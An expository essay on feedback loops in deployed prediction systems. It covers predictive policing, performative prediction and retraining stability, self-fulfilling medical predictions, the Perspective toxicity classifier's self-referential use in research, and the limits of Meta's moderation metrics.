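Ensign and colleagues proved that runaway feedback occurs in their model, and the simulations of Oakland and Baltimore reproduced it with real crime records. There is much less evidence about how strong the feedback is in working police departments. The Los Angeles trial tested a system that mostly avoided the problem by using public reports, and RAND followed the people on Chicago's list for only a year. None of these studies compared a deployed system's predictions over several years with an independent measure of crime.

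A police department could partly check its model's predictions by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen places. If officers found much more crime there than the model predicted, the department would know that its records had missed it. Surveys asking people whether they have been victims of crime would also help, though they are usually too small to describe individual neighbourhoods and don't cover offences without a clear victim.

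Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, but predictive policing continues elsewhere. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* called the results of predictive policing mixed and urged police to confirm that their tools work. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites West Midlands Police's knife-crime model as an example of a deployed system. It warns that feedback is a greater risk for offences that officers find through stop and search than for those that the public reports. The EU has banned some predictions about whether an individual will commit a crime.

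The US Border Patrol flags unusual journeys, which extends prediction from neighbourhoods to individual drivers. Laperruque reports that stops based on this kind of prediction appear to be increasing. Officers who search a flagged car learn whether it contains drugs, but they miss a smuggler who takes an ordinary route unless someone stops that car for another reason.

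## Retraining on outcomes that the score has influenced

Patrol locations affect which crimes the police record, but a prediction can also affect whether the predicted event happens. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her more interest, and the higher payments make a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce predictions that influence the outcome they predict, which they call performative. If she defaults, her case will count as evidence in the training data for the bank's next model that people like her are bad risks.

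In the claims office, a score can influence the recorded outcome without changing any claimant's behaviour. An investigator who sees "high fraud risk" may search the file for longer and read an odd payslip less charitably. The office then records more fraud among people with high scores, even if they are no more dishonest than anyone else. In the training data, these findings look the same as those an investigator would have reached without the score.

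### Stable models

Institutions usually retrain a model every so often on recent cases. If the model influences those cases, each version changes the data that will train the next. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce would give the same model back. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters *θ*, and let ℓ(*z*; *θ*′) be the error that a model with parameters *θ*′ makes on case *z*. The model *θ* is stable if

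*θ* = arg min over *θ*′ of E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*′)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Every alternative *θ*′ is evaluated on cases that *θ* helped to produce, which ignores how the cases would have differed if *θ*′ had been in use. An institution can check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that finding the model that would make the smallest errors on the cases it helps to produce is much harder, because the answer depends on models that nobody has deployed. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the best one.

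Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data "do not refute the optimality of the model". Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an extreme example. An event's probability is one percentage point above the public forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% will see the event happen about half the time, as predicted. A forecast of 0% would have lowered the event's probability to 1%, so the forecaster would have been right 99% of the time. The 50% forecast has almost the largest squared error possible in this example, but the data collected under it do not show this.

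These comparisons are all between scores and recorded outcomes, and none involves the statute. If high scores lead the office to record honest mistakes as fraud, a stable model will predict those records accurately, and testing it on current data won't reveal the problem.

### Hardt's recursion

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, presents a model simple enough to calculate where retraining leads. Let *f*ₜ(*x*) be the score that version *t* gives to cases with features *x*. While that version is in use, the average recorded outcome for those cases is

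*αf*∗(*x*) + *βf*ₜ(*x*).

Here *f*∗, which Hardt calls the stable signal, is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and *α* is its strength. The number *β* measures the model's influence. If *β* is 0.5, raising a claimant's score by ten percentage points raises the chance that the office records fraud by five points.

Suppose the office retrains by minimising squared error. Among cases with the same features, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average outcome, so with enough data the next version is

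*f*ₜ₊₁ = *αf*∗ + *βf*ₜ.

A stable score *f* must satisfy *f* = *αf*∗ + *βf*, which gives *f* = *αf*∗/(1 − *β*) as long as *β* isn't 1. Subtracting this first equation from the update rule *f*ₜ₊₁ = *αf*∗ + *βf*ₜ gives *f*ₜ₊₁ − *f* = *β*(*f*ₜ − *f*), so each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable score by *β*. Unless the model starts at the stable score, it converges to it only if *β* lies between −1 and 1.

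If *β* is exactly 1 and the independent part *αf*∗ is positive, there is no stable score. An independent part of 0.05 would add five percentage points at every retraining until the formula gave impossible scores above 100%. Hardt shows that the same recursion can describe log-odds instead of probabilities, which avoids this problem.

### Two groups with the same independent signal

Suppose the office would record fraud for 5% of claimants in each of two groups if everyone's score were zero. When a score is high, investigators give group B less benefit of the doubt than group A, so *β* is 0.8 for group B and 0.5 for group A. Both groups start with an accurate score of 5%.

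| Number of retrainings | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 22.9% |
| Stable score | 10.0% | 25.0% |

The stable scores are 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.10 for group A and 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25 for group B. At these scores, the office records fraud for 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 10% of group A and 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 25% of group B. The score itself accounts for half of group A's recorded fraud and four fifths of group B's. But because the scores match the records, anyone who compared them would conclude that the model was perfectly calibrated and that group B committed two and a half times as much fraud as group A.

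Unequal influence can even put the groups in the wrong order. If group A's independent rate were 8% instead of 5%, its stable score would be 16%, still below group B's 25%.

### Scores that reproduce themselves

Hardt's theorem assumes that *α* is greater than 0. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 1, the recursion becomes *f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ, so retraining leaves every score unchanged.

An office that records "fraud" whenever the model flags a claim soon gets into this position. If a claimant's score of 30% is above the threshold, the office records her as a fraudster in the training data. If the features can distinguish flagged claims from unflagged ones, the next model will score her at 100% and everyone below the threshold at 0%. After that, retraining changes nothing. Every recorded outcome is a copy of the model's output, so none can refute it. A bank statement could refute the model only if the office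 let the statement change the record, and then *α* would no longer be zero.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when a model's outputs gradually replace human labels in the training data. They found that retraining can make a model more useful while also amplifying its biases. The amplification has a limit if the models stay well calibrated, which they often did when their outputs resembled random draws from the predicted probabilities. For the claims office, this would mean that of every ten claims with a score of 30%, it labels three as fraud instead of all ten. The total would then be about right, but the office would still be choosing the three at random.

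### Recovering a weak signal

Hardt's main result, however, is that strong feedback does not have to make a model steadily worse. Suppose a click on a website depends 90% on how prominently the model displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Then *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.9, so the stable score is 0.1*f*∗/(1 − 0.9), which equals *f*∗, the item's quality. The model approaches this score slowly, because each retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error. After 22 retrainings, about 10% of the original error is left.

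If *β* is greater than 1, the scores grow without limit unless the institution restrains them. Hardt does this with regularisation, a penalty on large scores that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Adding a penalty of *δf*² to the squared error changes the recursion to

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*αf*∗ + *βf*ₜ)/(1 + *δ*).

The scores now converge to the stable score *αf*∗/(1 + *δ* − *β*) whenever the size of *β* is less than 1 + *δ*. With *α* at 0.1, *β* at 3 and *δ* at 6, the stable score is 0.025*f*∗, which is far too small an estimate of *f*∗ but ranks every case in the right order. In Hardt's terms, retraining has recovered the direction of the signal. Rescaling all the scores to a fixed overall size after each retraining also recovers the direction for any positive *β*, though convergence is slower when *β* is large compared with *α*.

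Hardt also applies the idea to language models that train partly on their own output. The same arithmetic would apply to a claims office if independent reviewers supplied a tenth of its training labels, across all kinds of claim, and the model's own predicted probabilities supplied the rest. If each version trained only on the latest batch, each retraining would remove a tenth of the remaining error. If the office kept all its old data, the error would shrink extremely slowly, because earlier models' labels would stay in the pool. If that pool started at the size of one batch, about half of the original error would remain after a thousand retrainings. An office that introduces independent reviews should therefore also consider discarding the labels its earlier models produced.

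### Limits of the stable-signal result

Hardt writes that the stabilising effect is "directional, not absolute". This is acceptable for a website that only needs to rank videos, but an agency that flags everyone with a score above 20% first needs to work out how far the penalty has shrunk the scores. The agency can estimate *β* from successive versions of the model if nothing else is changing.

The ranking is also reliable only if the model influences every case equally. For groups A and B, a penalty of *δ* = 1 changes the stable scores from 10% and 25% to 3.3% and 4.2%. This brings the groups much closer, and a larger penalty would bring them closer still. But at *δ* = 1 each score is only half the recorded rate for its group, so the unpenalised model would do better on an ordinary accuracy test, even though it treats the groups less equally. The improvement also depends on investigators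 reacting less to lower scores. If they always open the 500 highest-scoring files, shrinking every score won't change their behaviour.

Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. A lender that rejects everyone below a cut-off breaks this assumption. In the urn model of policing, discoveries from an area depend entirely on patrols going there, so the records contain no independent signal to recover.

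The most important limit for a working definition is that *f*∗, the part of the outcome that the current model doesn't influence, may come from biased records. If the claims office trains on repayment orders, *f*∗ includes the orders it would have sent to people who misread a form even without the model. If police had been making more drug arrests in some neighbourhoods for decades before they bought any software, that pattern is part of *f*∗ too. Another institution's score could also be part of it, since the model doesn't influence that score. Retraining might remove the distortion that the model added but keep all the others.

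The signal may also change while the institution is retraining. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies cases where the data change partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons. Hardt shows that if the model's influence stays below a fixed limit, the model can still stop depending on its starting point in these cases, but it may never settle. These results are mathematical, and Hardt doesn't measure *β* in any working agency, so a claims office can't assume that its own influence is small or equal across groups.

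### Self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the outcome less likely. In Hardt's recursion, self-defeating predictions have a negative *β*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Patients with high scores get follow-up care, which keeps some of them from returning.

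Suppose 30% of a group of patients would return without follow-up care, and each percentage point of predicted risk brings enough care to lower the actual rate by half a point. The first version of the model predicts 30%. Later versions, each retrained on the outcomes that followed the previous prediction, predict 15%, 22.5% and 18.8%, and eventually settle at 20%. This prediction is accurate only because the patients receive the care that comes with it. If a manager took 20% to be their underlying risk and cancelled the care, 30% of them would return.

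Self-defeating predictions can make a good model look bad, but a harmful model can also look good because its predictions are self-fulfilling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

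Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 25% without it. Withholding radiotherapy from the second group widens the gap in survival from 20 points to 35. If the groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, so it seems better at telling survivors from non-survivors. A calibration check would show that the model still predicts 40% survival for patients who now survive only 25% of the time. But the usual remedy for poor calibration is retraining, after which the model would correctly predict 25%, and the hospital would have even more reason to withhold treatment.

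An increase in AUC doesn't always indicate harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that what a change in AUC means depends on whether the outcome is desirable and whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. For example, if nobody used to get an effective drug and doctors start giving it to people at high risk of a heart attack, the AUC falls because the drug works. Their proofs cover a simple case with one treatment and two kinds of patient. In that setting, they also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it hasn't changed any outcomes.

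*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a hospital denies ECMO to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, stem-cell transplant patients may fall below that cutoff. Their survival rate may then drop without the treatment, and if ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out.

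A prediction can also prevent people from learning whether it was right, even if it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* uses the term "operative" for predictions that alter only how an outcome comes about. For example, a patient who would have died anyway might die after doctors withdraw life support because of a low score. The doctors can't learn from this death whether the prediction was right. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how a model's errors are even harder to separate from the effects of treatment when treatment also changes for other reasons, such as a new standard of care.

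### Thresholds and the 2026 results on stability

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after publication. On a graph of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

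Retraining may never settle if outcomes change abruptly when a score crosses a threshold. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of congestion is above 50%, so it stays clear, and fill it otherwise. No forecast can then be right. A model that retrains only on the latest day will predict 0%, then 100%, then 0% again, and be completely wrong every time. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use the mathematics of this example, which comes from the original 2020 paper, to show that a stable model may not exist. They also cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that pupils' chances of graduating jump at the cut-off for extra help.

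Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges if the error function is suitably curved and small changes to the model affect the data only slightly. Farina and Perdomo call such restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice" in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). Without them, a stable model can be extremely hard to find even if it exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that the search is PPAD-hard once the influence is slightly too strong for the 2020 guarantee. This puts it among fixed-point problems that computer scientists consider intractable in general.

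Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the institution choose at random from several models. They prove that a stable mixture exists however people respond. Many ordinary training methods produce one if the institution keeps the successive versions and picks among them at random. On the congested road, a model retrained daily on all the days so far predicts 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, gradually approaching 50%. The road is congested about half the time, so the later forecasts are right on average, although they give a driver almost no information.

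The method in the second paper greatly reduces the number of models an institution has to try. For a model with *d* parameters and a tolerated error of *ε*, it needs roughly *d* log(1/*ε*) deployments, and for small errors no method can do much better. A model with 100 parameters could still require hundreds of deployments, while Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen a year. A mixture would also create a problem for a benefits agency, since two claimants with identical files could get different scores depending on which model the computer happened to pick.

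*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for equilibrium and argues that institutions should instead keep examining how their models affect people. The objection is too sweeping for a website that ranks videos, where an unstable model is a nuisance and Hardt's result offers a remedy. It is stronger for the claims office, where scores that shift with every retraining might at least prompt someone to ask why. Group B's stable score of 25% would match the records every year, so it would be less likely to raise questions.

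## Content moderation systems graded by their own output

Unlike a loan, an online comment has no later outcome that could show whether its score was right. To check a moderation system, people have to read and judge comments, which is slow and often distressing. Researchers and companies have therefore let classifiers do much of the judging, and have sometimes used a classifier to check the effects of its own earlier decisions.

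### Perspective from 2017 to 2026

The best-documented case is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against harassment and censorship. A website sends Perspective text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women the Gamergate campaign had targeted with online abuse. Nieman Lab reported that Jigsaw released the tool in February 2017 and tested it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia. According to Quartz, people found within a day or so that it rated "garbage truck" and "hate is bad" as overwhelmingly toxic.

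Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because models like Perspective always make some mistakes. The New York Times used its scores to sort comments for human moderators. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used them to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a person. By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

Developers of language models then found other uses for Jigsaw's moderation tool. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, Jigsaw's engineering lead, said they could use it to find and remove toxic text in their training data, and later to score the finished model's output. She called the second use the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models, and named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had adopted it.

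Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers users no direct help moving to another.

### Two definitions of toxicity

Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of the discussion, so a blunt remark that nobody minds would not qualify.

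The people who labelled the training data worked from a different definition. Rieder and Skop found that the instructions covered rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a four-point scale, without seeing the conversation it came from, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the instructions changed an "and" to an "or", so the model learned from labels that don't match the definition Jigsaw gave its users.

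Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 100 are rude, 60 are likely to drive someone away, and 40 are both. Then 40 comments are toxic under the published definition and 120 under the instructions. The word "otherwise" can also be read more mildly, as implying that rude comments drive people away. The two texts would then agree wherever that is true.

The link between rudeness and people leaving may often not hold. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Time spent on a feed is an imperfect test, since a quarrel can entertain spectators while its target leaves, but the result suggests that rudeness and leaving are separate things. A labeller who sees a comment without its conversation can only guess whether it would make someone leave.

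Readers also disagree about what is toxic, and a single label for each comment hides that disagreement. In a survey of 17,280 people, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, with other factors held constant.

The score is also easy to misread. Jigsaw described it as the likelihood that a reader would find the comment toxic, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that nine in ten comments with a score of 0.9 in that dataset are toxic. A score of 0.9 then raises the odds that a comment is toxic from 1:1 to 9:1. On a news site where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of 32%, so an editor who deleted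 every comment with that score would mostly be deleting acceptable ones.

### One tool as filter, labeller and examiner

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and sorted them by what the researchers had done with it.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing it, or comparing another classifier with it | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
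| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective as the measuring instrument, so its mistakes carried over into their results. Even the papers that tested Perspective often compared its scores with labels from the same annotation scheme, so agreement showed only that its scores matched the scheme.

The problem is worst when developers use Perspective at several stages. They score a large collection of web text with it and delete what it flags before training a language model. Researchers also use its scores as training labels for new toxicity classifiers. Finally, they use Perspective, or a benchmark labelled by Perspective, to grade the resulting models.

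Suppose a developer collects 10,000 posts, of which careful readers would call 1,000 toxic. Perspective flags 700 of these. It also flags 300 harmless posts in which people mention being gay or write in African-American English, because it tends to overrate the toxicity of such posts. The developer deletes all 1,000 flagged posts and trains a language model on the rest, which include the 300 toxic posts that Perspective missed, perhaps because their insults were indirect. If the model goes on to write indirect insults, Perspective will miss those too and give the model a good grade. The grade also won't reflect the loss of the 300 harmless posts, although the model may now be worse at writing for and about the people who wrote them.

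Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the field's working definition of toxicity "collapsed into a single system's decision threshold". Researchers often chose that threshold themselves, for example 0.5 or 0.7, and many papers don't report it. The proposed remedy is to use different tools to label training data and to evaluate the models trained on it.

The mechanism is convincing, but the size of its effect is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues call their work a position paper and acknowledge that their claims about the loop rest on qualitative evidence and the literature search. They did not measure how much any error grew between filtering and grading. They also assigned each paper to one main use, so their counts can't show how many language models went through both stages.

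A further limitation, in Jigsaw's favour, is that critics had plenty to examine because Jigsaw published training data, documentation and tests of its own model's bias, while closed competitors have left much less evidence of their failures. Jigsaw found early on that its model rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, published the result and ran a public competition to reduce the problem. Vasserman also warned developers that heavy filtering could leave a model unable to discuss some identities.

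Researchers outside the loop could also still show that Perspective was wrong. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that a moderator relying on it would act against four times as many tweets in German as in English translations of the same tweets. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi term of abuse that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. They also cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which Perspective, at its best threshold, reached an F1 score of only 0.33 against human judgements of incivility. The field published such findings and kept using Perspective as its standard. The score had become the working definition of toxicity in the benchmarks, even though many of the benchmarks' users could have read why it was unreliable.

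### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not ask for an older version. It had a mailing list but told users it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how the retraining affected RealToxicityPrompts, the most widely used test of whether language models write toxic text.

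The test uses about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, each cut in two. A language model continues the first part, called the prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation. Prompts count as toxic if Perspective scores them above 0.5. The published scores dated from before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023.

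| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 46% on these counts, although the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts lost the label and 232 gained it. Neither the prompts nor Jigsaw's published definition had changed, so this is a rare measurement of a change in the working definition alone.

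The change also affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranked 37 language models and added new ones over time. Each model kept the scores it received when it was added. In April 2023, about six months after HELM began, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' old continuations. The share counted as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

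These moves in rank came from small changes in score. The toxic share for text-curie-001 fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but many models were so close that it passed twelve of them. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone choosing among them would have made much the same choice with either set of scores. The order of the models lower down was never reliable.

### Whether the newer scores were better

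In the most extreme cases, the newer scores were obviously better. The older model gave 0.87 to "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club", and the newer one gave it 0.01. The score for a prompt defining arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose for several obscene compound words that the older model had missed. These changes all brought Perspective closer to its written definition.

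But these examples come from the ten largest changes in each direction, out of more than 10,000. Many of the other prompts that stopped being classified as toxic contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex". This could mean that the model had correctly stopped penalising the mere mention of a group, or that it had begun to miss racist remarks. Pozzobon and colleagues did not have people relabel the prompts, so the overall change in accuracy is unknown.

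The dataset also exaggerates how much more lenient Perspective had become. A quarter of its sentences were chosen because the older model had scored them at 0.75 or above. Most web text is harmless, so a group chosen this way will include many sentences that the older model had got wrong, like the one about the football club. Any retrained model that made different mistakes would have lowered many of those scores, even if it flagged just as much ordinary text as before. Some of the leniency was real, however, because scores also fell for text that nobody had selected by its score. For UDDIA, a detoxification method published only a few months earlier, the average score of the worst of 25 continuations fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

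Even an update that only improved the classifier would have misled researchers, because they were comparing new scores with old ones. Suppose one lab reported in 2020 that 20% of its model's output was toxic, and another reported 11% for its own model in 2023. The second model would seem almost twice as clean, though both might have written the same text. The UDDIA paper made this kind of comparison between its own results and rival methods' scores taken from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA looked worse relative to its rivals.

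The same would apply to a newspaper that held back every comment scoring above 0.7. After an update to the classifier, it would start publishing comments it used to hold, even though no editor had decided to relax the rules. Readers might well prefer the result, but even if the editors noticed, they would have no record of when or why their standard had changed.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all the text they compare and to record the date. Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective after it closes, so Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026, as a fixed baseline for later tools.

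### Meta's proactive rate

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes regular statistics on how it enforces its rules. One of them, the proactive rate, is often very high. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as

content acted on before any user reported it ÷ all content acted on.

The denominator contains only posts that Meta acted on, so abusive posts that neither the software nor a moderator caught do not appear in the calculation. Suppose users publish a million hateful posts in a month and Meta removes 40,000 of them.

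| | Removed before a report | Removed after a report | Proactive rate | Share of hateful posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 38,000 | 2,000 | 95% | 4% |
| Users give up reporting | 38,000 | 0 | 100% | 3.8% |
| Software also removes 40,000 harmless posts | 78,000 | 2,000 | 97.5% | 4% |

The rate rises when users stop reporting abuse, and also when the software starts deleting harmless posts that nobody had reported. Using it to grade the detection software assumes that the software's removals are correct and that it misses little. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* makes the first assumption by describing the denominator as the "violating content we actioned".

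The 4% in this example is close to a real estimate. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021 suggested that the company might be acting on as little as 3–5% of hate speech on Facebook. Facebook (2021) replied that critics were misconstruing the proactive rate. It said the rate was only meant to show the share of removed content that the company had found itself, which had been very small in 2016. It also said that it set a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts that described or condemned hate speech.

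This is a fair account of what the number means, and Meta warns on its own page that the rate leaves out violations the company failed to detect. But Meta also calls the rate an indicator of "how effectively we detect violations" on that page, which encourages the interpretation the company complained about. A reader who sees that software found 95% of removed hate speech can easily conclude that it found 95% of all hate speech.

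### Prevalence and the people who label the sample

Meta's better measure is prevalence, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls the company's most important metric. Prevalence estimates how often people see content that breaks the rules. Meta draws a random sample of views, reviewers label the content, and the share of views with violations is the estimate. If reviewers find ten violations in 10,000 views, prevalence is 0.1%. A post that the software missed is as likely to be sampled as any other post with as many views, so prevalence can reveal failures that the proactive rate doesn't count.

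Facebook pointed out in the same 2021 reply that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half. This is compatible with the leaked estimate, because a company can show a hateful post to fewer people without removing it, and a few widely seen posts account for more views than many obscure ones.

Prevalence still depends on the reviewers' standard. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram had gone from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. It attributed the apparent rise to better training and review procedures, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Measured prevalence thus grew by about half, apparently without users seeing more nudity. Unlike Jigsaw, Meta disclosed the cause beside the figure, so readers could discount the change.

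Meta announced in the same report, in March 2026, that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. It did not say whether the models that label the samples are separate from those that remove posts. This matters because a single model doing both jobs without human help would already have removed most of the abuse it could recognise. The abuse users still saw would be mainly the kind it couldn't recognise, so it would label that abuse harmless when it appeared in the sample. Measured prevalence could then approach zero however much abuse remained. Blind review of part of the sample could prevent this.

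In late 2025 Meta also began to publish its enforcement precision, which Social Media Today explains as the percentage of removals that were correct. At the end of June 2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This fills a gap, since mistaken removals count as successes in the proactive rate. Meta has also presented the same mistakes more flatteringly, saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. Because people post hundreds of billions of items, that would still allow for 100 million or more mistakes.

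Policy changes also affect these figures. *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, in The Jerusalem Post, describes how Meta began in January 2025 to rely less on searching for hateful content and more on user reports. A lower proactive rate after that date therefore doesn't mean the software got worse. Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged in the first half of 2026, while an outside group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. Both could be right, because Meta counts only what its current rules forbid, across everything people see, and a campaign group may use a broader definition or look at a narrower set of comments.

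An outside advisory group judged Meta's metrics reasonable, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) covers the controls over how the company calculates them. Sound controls make it more likely that the 95% proactive rate was calculated correctly, but the rate still doesn't measure how much abuse the company catches.

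### Models that read a written policy

Perspective's definition of toxicity was implicit in its training labels, so changing it meant collecting new labels and retraining. Some newer moderation models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, take a written policy as input with each post and classify whether the post breaks it. If a forum decides to allow swearing, it can delete the sentence that forbids it, and the model should stop flagging swearing.

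This makes it easier to keep a working definition close to a written one. The policy is in plain language, so people without technical training can argue about it, and a user whose post is removed can ask which sentence it broke. A forum can also download either model and run the same version for years, which Perspective never allowed.

But the model may not read the same text that users see. A company might publish one policy and give the model a longer version with examples and exceptions. In the same way, an "and" in Jigsaw's public definition became an "or" in the working instructions. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the prompt for these models chooses the definition, and that people track changes to prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model.

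A newer model may also interpret the same policy differently and give the same post a different verdict. Some companies make this change hard to notice. OpenAI's moderation service, which uses fixed categories instead of a custom policy, offers its current model under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change.

There is also some doubt about how closely language models attend to what they are judging. Developers now often use them as judges, meaning that one model decides whether a piece of text meets some criterion. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven such judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They made small edits to each claim and checked whether the verdict changed. For a judge *J*, a claim *x* and an edited claim *Tx*, they measured

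*S* = Pr[*J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*)] for edits that leave the correct verdict the same, and

*R* = Pr[*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*)] for edits that change it.

An ideal judge scores 1 on both *S* and *R*. A judge that gave every claim the same verdict would score 1 on *S* and 0 on *R*, so consistency alone is no evidence that a judge understands the criterion. People, not models, decided which edits changed the correct verdict.

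When Chen and colleagues set the judges' thresholds so that *S* was at least 0.90, *S* came to 0.945 and *R* to 0.319. The judges were steady when they should have been, but they detected fewer than a third of the changes that mattered. All seven were better at detecting that a claim now covered more cases, such as all river basins instead of one, than that it had become more certain, as when "may improve" turned into "improves".

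Detecting overstatement in science differs from detecting abuse, and a model might handle threats better than hedges. The result still matters for moderation, because rules about speech often depend on equally small differences. "Someone should hurt him" and "someone hurt him" differ by one word, and only the first is a call for violence. A model that gave both the same label could look very reliable in a test that only reworded posts without changing their meaning.

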